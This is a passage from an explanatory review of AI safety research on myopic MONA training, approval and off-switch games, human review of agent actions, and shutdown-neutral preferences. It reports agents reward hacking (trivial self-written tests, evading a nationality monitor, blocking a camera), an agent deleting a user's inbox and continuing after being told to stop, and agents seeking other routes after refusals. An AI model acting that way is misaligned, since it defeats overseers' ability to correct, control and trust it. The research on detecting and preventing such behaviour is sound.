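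Farquhar and colleagues proved that this method can improve on imitation. If the approval is the exact value of letting an expert take over after the agent's action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert from any starting point. For example, a chess player who knew how often a grandmaster would win from the position after each possible move, and always picked the best move, would do at least as well as the grandmaster. But the guarantee needs exact valuations, which human overseers can't give.

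### Two tests with language models

In the coding environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the solution was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether they also used the solution's reward to train the test-writing step.

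After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the input unchanged. For the same problem, the MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on tests that the researchers had held back, so the myopic agents were more capable at the task people cared about.

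Gemini models had already had extensive training on similar problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Without that instruction, the ordinary agent still learned to cheat, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can restore a skill that the prompt had suppressed without teaching the agent to cheat, but not that it can teach a model something it could not do before.

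The second language-model test concerned loan decisions. The agent summarised an invented application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. Another model monitored the summary and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it 100 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average score without nationality was

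$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

and a perfect score with it was 1. MONA agents reached about 0.4. Ordinary training produced agents that scored higher and got round the monitor. The researchers confirmed this by changing the nationality on each application and leaving everything else alone. The ordinary agents' scores fell a long way and the MONA agents' scores did not move.

MONA scored up to 0.6 points lower per decision, but this does not show a large alignment tax, because the whole gap came from information that the designers did not want the agent to use. However, the honest task was very easy, requiring little more than comparing income with expenses, and a harder one might have shown a real loss.

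Farquhar and colleagues also report an environment where ordinary training didn't produce the collusion they expected. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and could collude by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, and ended up bidding much as they did under MONA. The three main comparisons therefore come from environments where ordinary training did lead agents to cheat, and they don't show how often it would do so elsewhere.

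### Varying the horizon and the forecasts

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The run ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points per step, with a limit of 50 steps. The designers' measure instead subtracts a point for the second box.

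Because the grid is small, the researchers could compute the approval exactly from a policy that does the task as intended. They then added random noise to imitate a less perceptive overseer, and varied the optimisation horizon from one step to the full 50.

With perfect forecasts, an agent with a one-step horizon did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier forecasts, the one-step agent failed more often, because a bad forecast sent it the wrong way and it couldn't look ahead to correct the mistake. A longer horizon fixed this, and even with very noisy forecasts, there was a middle range of horizons at which the agent usually succeeded without blocking the camera. Horizons in this range are long enough to include the reward for pushing one box into the hole, but too short to include the extra reward from blocking the camera.

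The middle range of horizons exists because the cheat takes longer than the honest solution. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. Developers of real systems won't know how long the shortest cheat takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservatively short horizon. A shorter horizon makes it harder for the agent to compensate for its overseer's bad forecasts, so a poor overseer reduces its capability more.

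A longer horizon does not always improve performance either. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which a one-step agent happens to take the best path and scores 91, while a two-step agent chooses another path and scores −91. They expect longer horizons to help in most cases, but could not prove this without strong assumptions about the environment.

Without any approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. But they cheated less than agents with very noisy approval, so bad forecasts can be worse than none. In a separate run, the researchers used MONA to train a neural network that always cheated, and it learned to do the task properly. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the cheat.

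### Why approval must not use real outcomes

Letting the agent act and basing the approval on the outcome would be easier. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan environment. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen copy of the model, which training never changed, made the loan decision. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

The cheating came back, even though the agent's horizon was still one step. Training reinforced any summary that led to a high-scoring decision, whether or not a person would have thought the summary was good, so the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. An overseer who approves actions based on a forecast rewards only those that look useful, while one who approves based on outcomes also rewards cheating that succeeds. The result supports Ngo's worry about overseers who wait to see results before they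 approve.

An overseer can base its approval on anything from a pure forecast to the real outcome. The safest option is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to judge how useful the action is assuming the agent will continue the work. The overseer could also use a prediction market, which might produce better forecasts, but traders who noticed a cheat would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the cheat without understanding it. An overseer who runs the whole task and copies the final reward has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect performance to rise and safety to fall from the first of these options to the last, but they didn't measure the trade-off in a realistic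 setting.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent will earn less measured reward than an ordinary one "almost by definition". Their example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance.

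For this reason they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still notice reward hacking and correct the reward before the hacking did serious harm, and recommended more monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot accept even rare, disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all. Training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to avoid detection.

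### A follow-up with learned approval

A real overseer would have to learn what to approve of. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tested learned approval in the same gridworld. Heath first checked the original comparison using Google DeepMind's released data. In that data, neural networks with ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, they never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time. This check confirms the published figures but did not involve rerunning the neural-network experiment.

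Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple statistical models. One predicted how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, the other how likely it was to be part of cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

Short training may explain most of this enormous apparent loss of capability. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. The result also comes mostly from single runs. The absence of cheating means little because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training could bring back the lost ability, the cheating, or both.

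### Feedback on steps and feedback on results

Before MONA, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of supervising a model's reasoning on school-level mathematics problems (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022). Outcome supervision checks only the final answer, while process supervision checks each step, which shows people more of what the model is doing. The table gives the results for a 70-billion-parameter model, which learned either from its own solutions that reached the right answer or from solutions written by people. Reasoning errors are the share of correct answers that the model reached through at least one wrong step.

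| How the model chose among its attempts | Feedback | Wrong final answers (%) | Reasoning errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Outcome | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Most common answer | Process | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Learned reward model | Outcome | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Learned reward model | Process | 14.8 | 4.4 |

Process feedback was no worse on final answers and clearly better on reasoning, though it needed more labelling by people.

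Another of their experiments came close to myopic training. They treated each line of a solution as a separate task, generated 96 candidates for the next line, and kept the one that a reward model judged most likely to be free of mistakes so far. The resulting model got 12.9 per cent of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7 per cent for a model trained on whole solutions chosen because their final answers were predicted to be correct. Training one step at a time therefore barely reduced accuracy here. But a line of school arithmetic is very easy to judge, and the researchers had built the reward model from a model trained on final answers, so it had already learned something from outcomes.

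In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argued more strongly for process supervision, claiming that it has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. At OpenAI, they collected 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps and used them to train a reward model that picked the best of many solutions to a problem. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science, this model picked a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time, while a reward model trained on final answers did so 63.8 per cent of the time.

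That claim doesn't carry over to myopia. Lightman and colleagues compared ways of choosing among finished solutions. They didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't shorten any agent's horizon. They also didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. Feedback on each step doesn't by itself make training myopic. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments received such feedback and still learned to cheat, because training credited earlier steps with later rewards.

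Developers have since moved a long way towards training on outcomes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 reasoning model largely by checking final answers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the decisions behind AI research projects, DeepSeek tried reward models for individual steps and dropped them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also found that using a learned model as the judge led to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reward hacking with a learned model of helpfulness too. Training could raise the reward while performance on complex reasoning got worse.

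DeepSeek's experience is a warning for MONA too, because an agent can fool a learned overseer within a single step. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, checking the result is probably safer than trusting a learned judge. But a learned judge can be safer when the agent influences the check, as it did by writing its own tests.

Work from 2026 on agents that carry out long tasks mostly assumes that training should use results. *MLExpert* (2026) lists several systems that learned to write code or search the web from environment feedback and the outcomes of whole runs. *T1* (2026), which describes a command-line agent, calls reinforcement learning on executed outcomes "the critical path" to autonomous software work. Its developers first used only a final pass or fail as the reward, but the agent never beat a model trained on examples, so they then used more detailed rewards from running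 the agent's work. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that final outcomes can be enough if the agent explores more and training keeps it from drifting. These projects differ in how they use results to train early actions, but none proposes training those actions without information from later results.

### Do rewards for single turns make an agent myopic?

When an agent makes fifty tool calls and fails, a single score at the end doesn't show which calls were useful. Several groups now give credit for each turn (one action by the agent and the response it gets). This slightly resembles MONA, but the credit comes from a different source.

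*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn by the change in how many of the task's acceptance checks the agent's work passes. Suppose a user wants an earlier wake-up alarm and the gym and work alarms turned off. The agent reads the list of alarms, changes the wake-up time and turns off the gym alarm, but forgets the work alarm. A reward based only on whether the whole task passed would give the agent nothing, while ProCredit gives it about 0.17 points for each of the two checks it passed. Each turn also gets credit for the progress made after it.

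| Turn | Reward for this turn alone | Credit including later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the list of alarms | 0 | 0.33 |
| Changes the wake-up time | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Turns off the gym alarm | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Reading the list changes nothing, so a myopic agent with only these rewards would have no reason to do it. ProCredit gives reading the list as much credit as changing the alarm because of what it leads to, so the training horizon is the whole task. A MONA overseer could also reward reading the list, but only by predicting that it would help.

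*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to agents that answer difficult questions by searching documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found. The turn earns credit if that likelihood rises. TRACE also counts progress over the next few turns and adds a reward for the final answer.

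Both methods depend on outcomes. TRACE uses the correct answer and the documents a search returned, while ProCredit inspects the environment after the agent has changed it. MONA rules out both kinds of feedback because they measure what an action did rather than how promising it looked. TRACE and ProCredit limit what an agent can gain by padding a run with useless turns, but they would still reinforce a multi-step plan that fooled the final checks.

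Developers want this information because models trained with it have improved. TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches, from 7.2 to 35.6, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. These figures compare each model before and after training, so they don't isolate the benefit of turn-level credit. ProCredit offers a more informative comparison, with the best method that used only final outcomes. On AppWorld, where agents complete everyday tasks across several apps, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 71.5 per cent of tasks with ProCredit and 67.5 per cent with the outcome-only method. For a 35-billion-parameter model, the lead was only 0.2 points. Larger models have fewer complete failures, so they have less to gain from credit for partial progress.

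### What discounting costs

A discount factor below 1 also shortens an agent's horizon, but gradually, by giving rewards less weight the later they arrive. Ma and colleagues trained their agents with discount factors of 1 and 0.95, applied at each turn. The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks the agents completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ | Points lost |
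|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 71.5 | 68.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 billion | 78.2 | 68.2 | 10.0 |
| 35 billion | 78.7 | 65.1 | 13.5 |

The 3-point loss could be noise, since discounted runs of the smallest model varied by about that much, but the larger losses are less likely to be. In a successful run of 20 turns, a discount factor of 0.95 leaves the first turn with 38 per cent of the final reward. Training then favours shorter runs, even when a task needs more turns. The 9-billion-parameter agent trained with discounting had runs 20 per cent shorter than those of an agent with standard outcome training, and the losses were mainly on medium and hard tasks.

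Milder discounting can be harmless. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) applied it to models that reason at length before answering mathematics problems. The discount made a correct answer worth slightly less for each extra word or word fragment of reasoning. The models' answers became substantially shorter without losing accuracy. But accuracy falls once discounting pushes answers below the length they need, and that threshold depends on the problem and the model.

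Suppose a model can work through a problem in ten steps and always be right, or guess in one step and be right 60 per cent of the time. If a reward at the first step counts in full and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the careful method is worth $\gamma^9$ and the guess is worth 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the careful method is worth more, at 0.91. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth only 0.39, so the model learns to guess. The careful method is worth more only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.945, or about 0.995 if it takes 100 steps. A discount that is harmless on short tasks can therefore teach a model to guess on long ones.

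These experiments shortened the horizon without adding any forecast of later benefits, so an overseer who forecast those benefits well might recover some of the performance that Ma and colleagues' agents lost. The mild discounting that doesn't reduce performance also gives little of the protection myopia is meant to provide. In Camera Dropbox, with a discount factor of 0.99, a second box pushed into the hole 20 steps later would still be worth 0.82 points, easily enough to make blocking the camera worthwhile.

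## When does waiting for human approval make an agent less useful?

A corrigible agent has to stop when the people responsible tell it to, but most definitions of corrigibility don't require it to ask permission first. But people can only prevent a bad action if they hear about it beforehand, so developers often make agents pause for approval. Each pause delays the work and takes up a reviewer's attention, and the reviewer may veto an action that would have turned out well.

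### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the decision to pause as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain how much the human would value a particular action. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off, an outcome worth zero to both.

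If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, because the human allows good actions and blocks bad ones. Even a very confident robot then has no reason to disable its off switch.

Human error changes this. Suppose an action is worth 10 points with probability $p$ and −10 points otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. The expected scores are

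$$\text{acting: } 10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1) \qquad \text{waiting: } 10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$$

so waiting beats acting only if $e$ is below $1-p$.

| Chance that the action is good | Score for acting | Score for waiting if the human errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which waiting loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

In the middle row, the human's correct vetoes save 0.95 points on average and the wrong ones lose 0.45. As an agent gets better at choosing actions, its supervisor has fewer mistakes to catch and more good actions to block by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

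If each question also takes $c$ points off the agent's score, waiting is better only when $e$ is below $1 - p - c/10$. With a deduction of half a point per question, an agent that is more than 95 per cent sure does better on average by not asking, even if the human is never wrong.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic human. With $\beta = 5$, the human errs 12 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake, but 45 per cent of the time, little better than chance, when only 1 point is.

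For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human is discerning. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

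According to the formula, making a robot more uncertain makes it defer more. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified did wait more readily, but they produced less value. Value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What if the agent's confidence is wrong?

So far the robot has known the true value of $p$. Suppose instead that it is 99 per cent sure but right only 60 per cent of the time, and that its supervisor errs 5 per cent of the time. It will act without asking and score 2 points, whereas waiting would score 5.5. A rule that forced it to wait would gain 3.5 points in this case and lose 0.4 points whenever the robot's confidence was justified. The rule is worth having if the robot is this overconfident more than about one time in ten.

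*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies the same trade-off over many rounds. In each round a person orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot infers their preferences from all the orders so far. If its model of the person is right, a robot that acts on its best estimate outperforms one that always obeys, unless the person never gives a poor order. In the long run it disobeys only the poor orders. With a more erratic person, the robot eventually gains more from disobeying but takes longer to learn what they want.

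A robot with a wrong model of what its owner wants may do worse than one that simply obeys. Suppose a robot that books travel assumes its owner cares only about price and speed, but the owner gets seasick. The robot treats every order for a train as a mistake and books the ferry. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and some of them did worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors erred towards obedience and still did better than blindly obedient ones.

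They also tested a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether they fit its model. If they don't, it keeps obeying. This reduced the damage from a factor missing from the model and lost nothing in the long run when the model was sound. The trial works only if the robot's errors show up in those early orders, and a factor like seasickness might not matter until the first sea crossing.

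Ryan Carey makes a related objection in a reply to the off-switch game, summarised in *New paper* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. In the game, the robot's willingness to be switched off depends on its whole model of human preferences being right. Carey wants shutdown to work under weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified part of the system being correct. On this view, an agent loses points by deferring when it needn't, but its deference protects against harm if its model is wrong.

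### What if each side knows something the other doesn't?

A supervisor may also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that helps a person delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its deletion code suits version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

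| Operating system | Payoff from running old code | Payoff from running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which earns an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, because old code can do little harm and the person can infer from a request that the code is new. In this example, requiring the assistant to always ask loses 43 per cent of the achievable value, even though the person is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

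The loss disappears if the assistant can tell the person which code it has. The person then refuses both bad combinations, and an assistant that always defers averages 2 points. But partly improving the person's information doesn't always make deferring more attractive. Garber and colleagues constructed a variant where giving the person a more precise version number raises the best average from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant has to ask less often to reach it.

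Obeying an off switch can also make an agent less useful if the switch ends all its remaining work. In Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), an agent plays 100 rounds, choosing each time between an action worth −1 and one worth +1. It proposes the bad action first, and the person switches it off. In a single round this would be the best outcome, but with 99 rounds left the agent could still earn up to 99 points by staying on and proposing the good action, so an agent that maximises the score ignores the switch. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves the problem because the person can reject one proposal without ending the agent's work.

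### How delay adds up

Freedman and Gleave also imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up each mug or touching a cushion. It would never do anything its owner objected to, but would need so much attention that it would be practically useless.

Suppose a software agent has an hour of work to do and stops for approval 20 times, and each answer takes six minutes to arrive. The job takes $60 + 20 \times 6 = 180$ minutes. An agent ten times as fast finishes its own work in six minutes but still waits two hours for approval.

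| Approvals | Minutes for the original agent | Minutes for an agent ten times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 126 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 72 | 18 | 4 times |
| 0 | 60 | 6 | 10 times |

With 20 approvals, waiting takes up two thirds of the original agent's time and 95 per cent of the faster one's. The same approval rule therefore wastes a larger share of an agent's ability as agents get faster.

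The delay can be much longer than the time the person spends on approvals. If they need only 20 seconds to read each request, the 20 approvals take less than seven minutes of their time, and the rest of the two hours passes before they notice the requests. An agent loses less if it has other work to do while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. Each agent lacks some piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it.

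Each failed search makes another one less worthwhile. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the answer is in the files, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. That chance falls to 17 per cent after one failure and 10 per cent after two. Wang and colleagues found that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask a person early, because it can keep working while it waits for the reply. Across 864 simulated cases, their method of coordinating the agents' questions lowered a combined measure of delay, searching and interruptions by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules, without making the person any more available. However, the model assumes that people always answer correctly, and evidence from deployed agents suggests that this is unlikely to hold for approvals.

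### What people do with approval requests

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged that this prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Many users turned the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 previous sessions.

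*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users chose automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the approval request was uninformative. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

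Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who keep approval requests on approve 97 per cent of them. Most requests are harmless, so this figure doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Anthropic tested this more directly by having 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

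The off-switch arithmetic shows how little such approvals are worth. If 99 per cent of actions are good and each bad one loses 10 points, a perfect reviewer saves 0.1 points per request. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of the bad actions saves less than 0.014, even if they never veto a good one. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that pause less. But the decline over a session fits long-standing evidence that people learn to click through warnings. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires in this way and found that sending them every action can be less safe than sending them fewer.

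Agents run for longer when people stop approving each step. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions after Anthropic replaced individual approval requests with an automated check. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it finished at 5 a.m. with three proposed code changes.

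It is less clear how much extra output this produces. Among business customers, users of the automated check submit about 25 per cent more code changes, but early adopters may have been more productive anyway. At Anthropic itself, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The models also improved over those months, so better work may have led to fewer interventions rather than the reverse.

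### Some pauses make the agent more useful

In the February 2026 data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. In 35 per cent it offered a choice between approaches, and in others it needed test results, missing details or a password. Most of these stops don't come from a corrigibility rule, and an agent that skipped them would often do the wrong task.

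*LHAW* (2026) tested this by giving a Claude model incomplete instructions and varying what it was told about the user's time. When the model could consult a supervisor, its completion score was 64.9 per cent. When the user was a busy executive whose time was valuable, it asked fewer questions and scored 56 per cent. Each question was more useful, but asking too few still lowered the model's score by almost nine points.

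*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on vague requests about shopping, professional work and coding. Each model could question a simulated user before committing to one of 15 possible tasks. On average, the models chose the right task 22 to 32 per cent of the time, depending on the type of work, while people in the same setting did so 48 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 usually committed within two turns. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and stronger ones have appeared since, so current systems may do better.

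Timing matters too, because an agent that asks too early may ask something it would soon have answered for itself. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that none of the leading models it tested naturally asked at the most useful point in a long task. Some never asked, while another asked too much, in 52 per cent of sessions.

### Ways to ask less often

An agent stays more useful if it asks only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, which would mean one request in every 125 actions. Higher stakes also justify asking a less reliable person. If a bad action loses 500 points instead of 10, an agent that is 99 per cent sure should still ask as long as the person errs less than about a third of the time. In the original example, that limit was 1 per cent. *Rational Clarification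 by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) found that a question often adds nothing if the user can correct the agent afterwards.

This approach gives up protection against harm that builds up from innocent-looking steps. An agent might save a customer list in a folder and share the folder a week later. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. Two of the users Vorwerck interviewed have settled on a simple rule, letting the agent work freely except when it communicates with other people.

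Approving a whole plan instead of its steps saves more time. If the person spends 20 minutes on the plan and the agent then works without stopping, the hour-long job takes 80 minutes, or 26 with the faster agent. People also seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see and 3 per cent of individual requests, although plans may need changing more often. But a long plan is harder to judge than a single action, as Freedman and Gleave note, and the agent may discover halfway through that the plan doesn't fit the situation. It then has to ask again or depart from what the person approved.

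Standing rules can reduce the number of approval requests, but in one study they did not reliably save time and they weakened protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved every action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but setting them up offset any reliable time savings. They also blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions and then approved many actions they should have refused.

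Anthropic's automated check removes most of the waiting by having a second AI system review each action. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment where human testers caught 13.6 per cent. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agreed that this was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let 11 per cent through. The agent also now defers to another AI system instead of a person, who sees only what that system refers to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so blocking one command may not stop an agent from achieving the same thing another way.

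An agent loses the least usefulness when it can work without asking permission and people can still interrupt it. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active supervision and argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. This argument seems reasonable for software, which people can test before they release it. It is less convincing for emails and payments, where the harm may be done before anyone reacts, and for an agent that runs from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. with nobody watching.

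Interruption also protects people only if the agent stops when told to. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox without asking, and continued after the researcher told it to stop.

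## What does an agent lose if it has no preference about when it is shut down?

An agent that earns points by working usually earns more by working longer, so it has a reason to obstruct anyone who tells it to stop. Developers could remove that reason by training the agent not to care how long it runs. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that such an agent would let people shut it down even if its other goals were bad, and could still do useful work. Thornley offers this as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

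### The condition

A trajectory is a complete sequence of an agent's states and actions, ending in shutdown. Its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley's condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that satisfies POST can prefer one three-step trajectory to another, but has no preference between any three-step trajectory and any five-step one.

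Here, an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose a software agent can either run for one hour and fix one or three bugs, or run for two hours and fix five or eight. A POST agent never chooses to fix one bug or five, because it could fix more in the same time. It chooses at random between fixing three bugs in one hour and eight in two, and would still do so if it could fix 800 bugs in two hours.

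No ordinary scoring system produces this pattern. If three bugs in one hour and eight in two had equal scores, nine in two would score higher, and the agent would always choose it over three in one hour. Economists and philosophers call preferences like the POST agent's incomplete. Thornley gives the example of a customer who always prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. Most customers would prefer the mint to the pistachio if it were improved enough, but a POST agent never prefers a longer trajectory to a shorter one, however much the longer one is improved.

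Thornley wants incomplete preferences because of earlier theorems about agents with complete preferences. Such an agent is neutral about shutdown only when the short and long trajectories are exactly equally good. If the long one becomes slightly better, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, and if it becomes slightly worse, the agent has a reason to seek it.

### Why the agent would not pay to keep running

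An agent that obeyed shutdown orders at random would be a poor safeguard. Thornley argues that a POST agent would not do this outside training, because every real action leaves some chance of every trajectory length and only changes the probabilities. For example, an agent that blocks one off switch might still be shut down with another, and it might keep running even if it leaves the switch alone, because nobody presses it.

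The next step is to assume that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Suppose the ice cream shop gives away a free scoop and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. A customer who has no preference among the flavours won't bribe the staff to bias the wheel. Together with POST, this assumption gives a condition that Thornley calls Neutrality, under which the agent never shifts probability from one trajectory length to another if doing so makes it worse off at some length and better off at none.

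Thornley illustrates Neutrality with a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. The agent can either allow shutdown or resist it, using effort that could have made one paperclip.

| Action | Chance of shutdown after step 1 | Paperclips if shutdown comes after step 1 | Paperclips if it comes after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
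| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting whether it stops after step 1 or step 2, so it allows shutdown.

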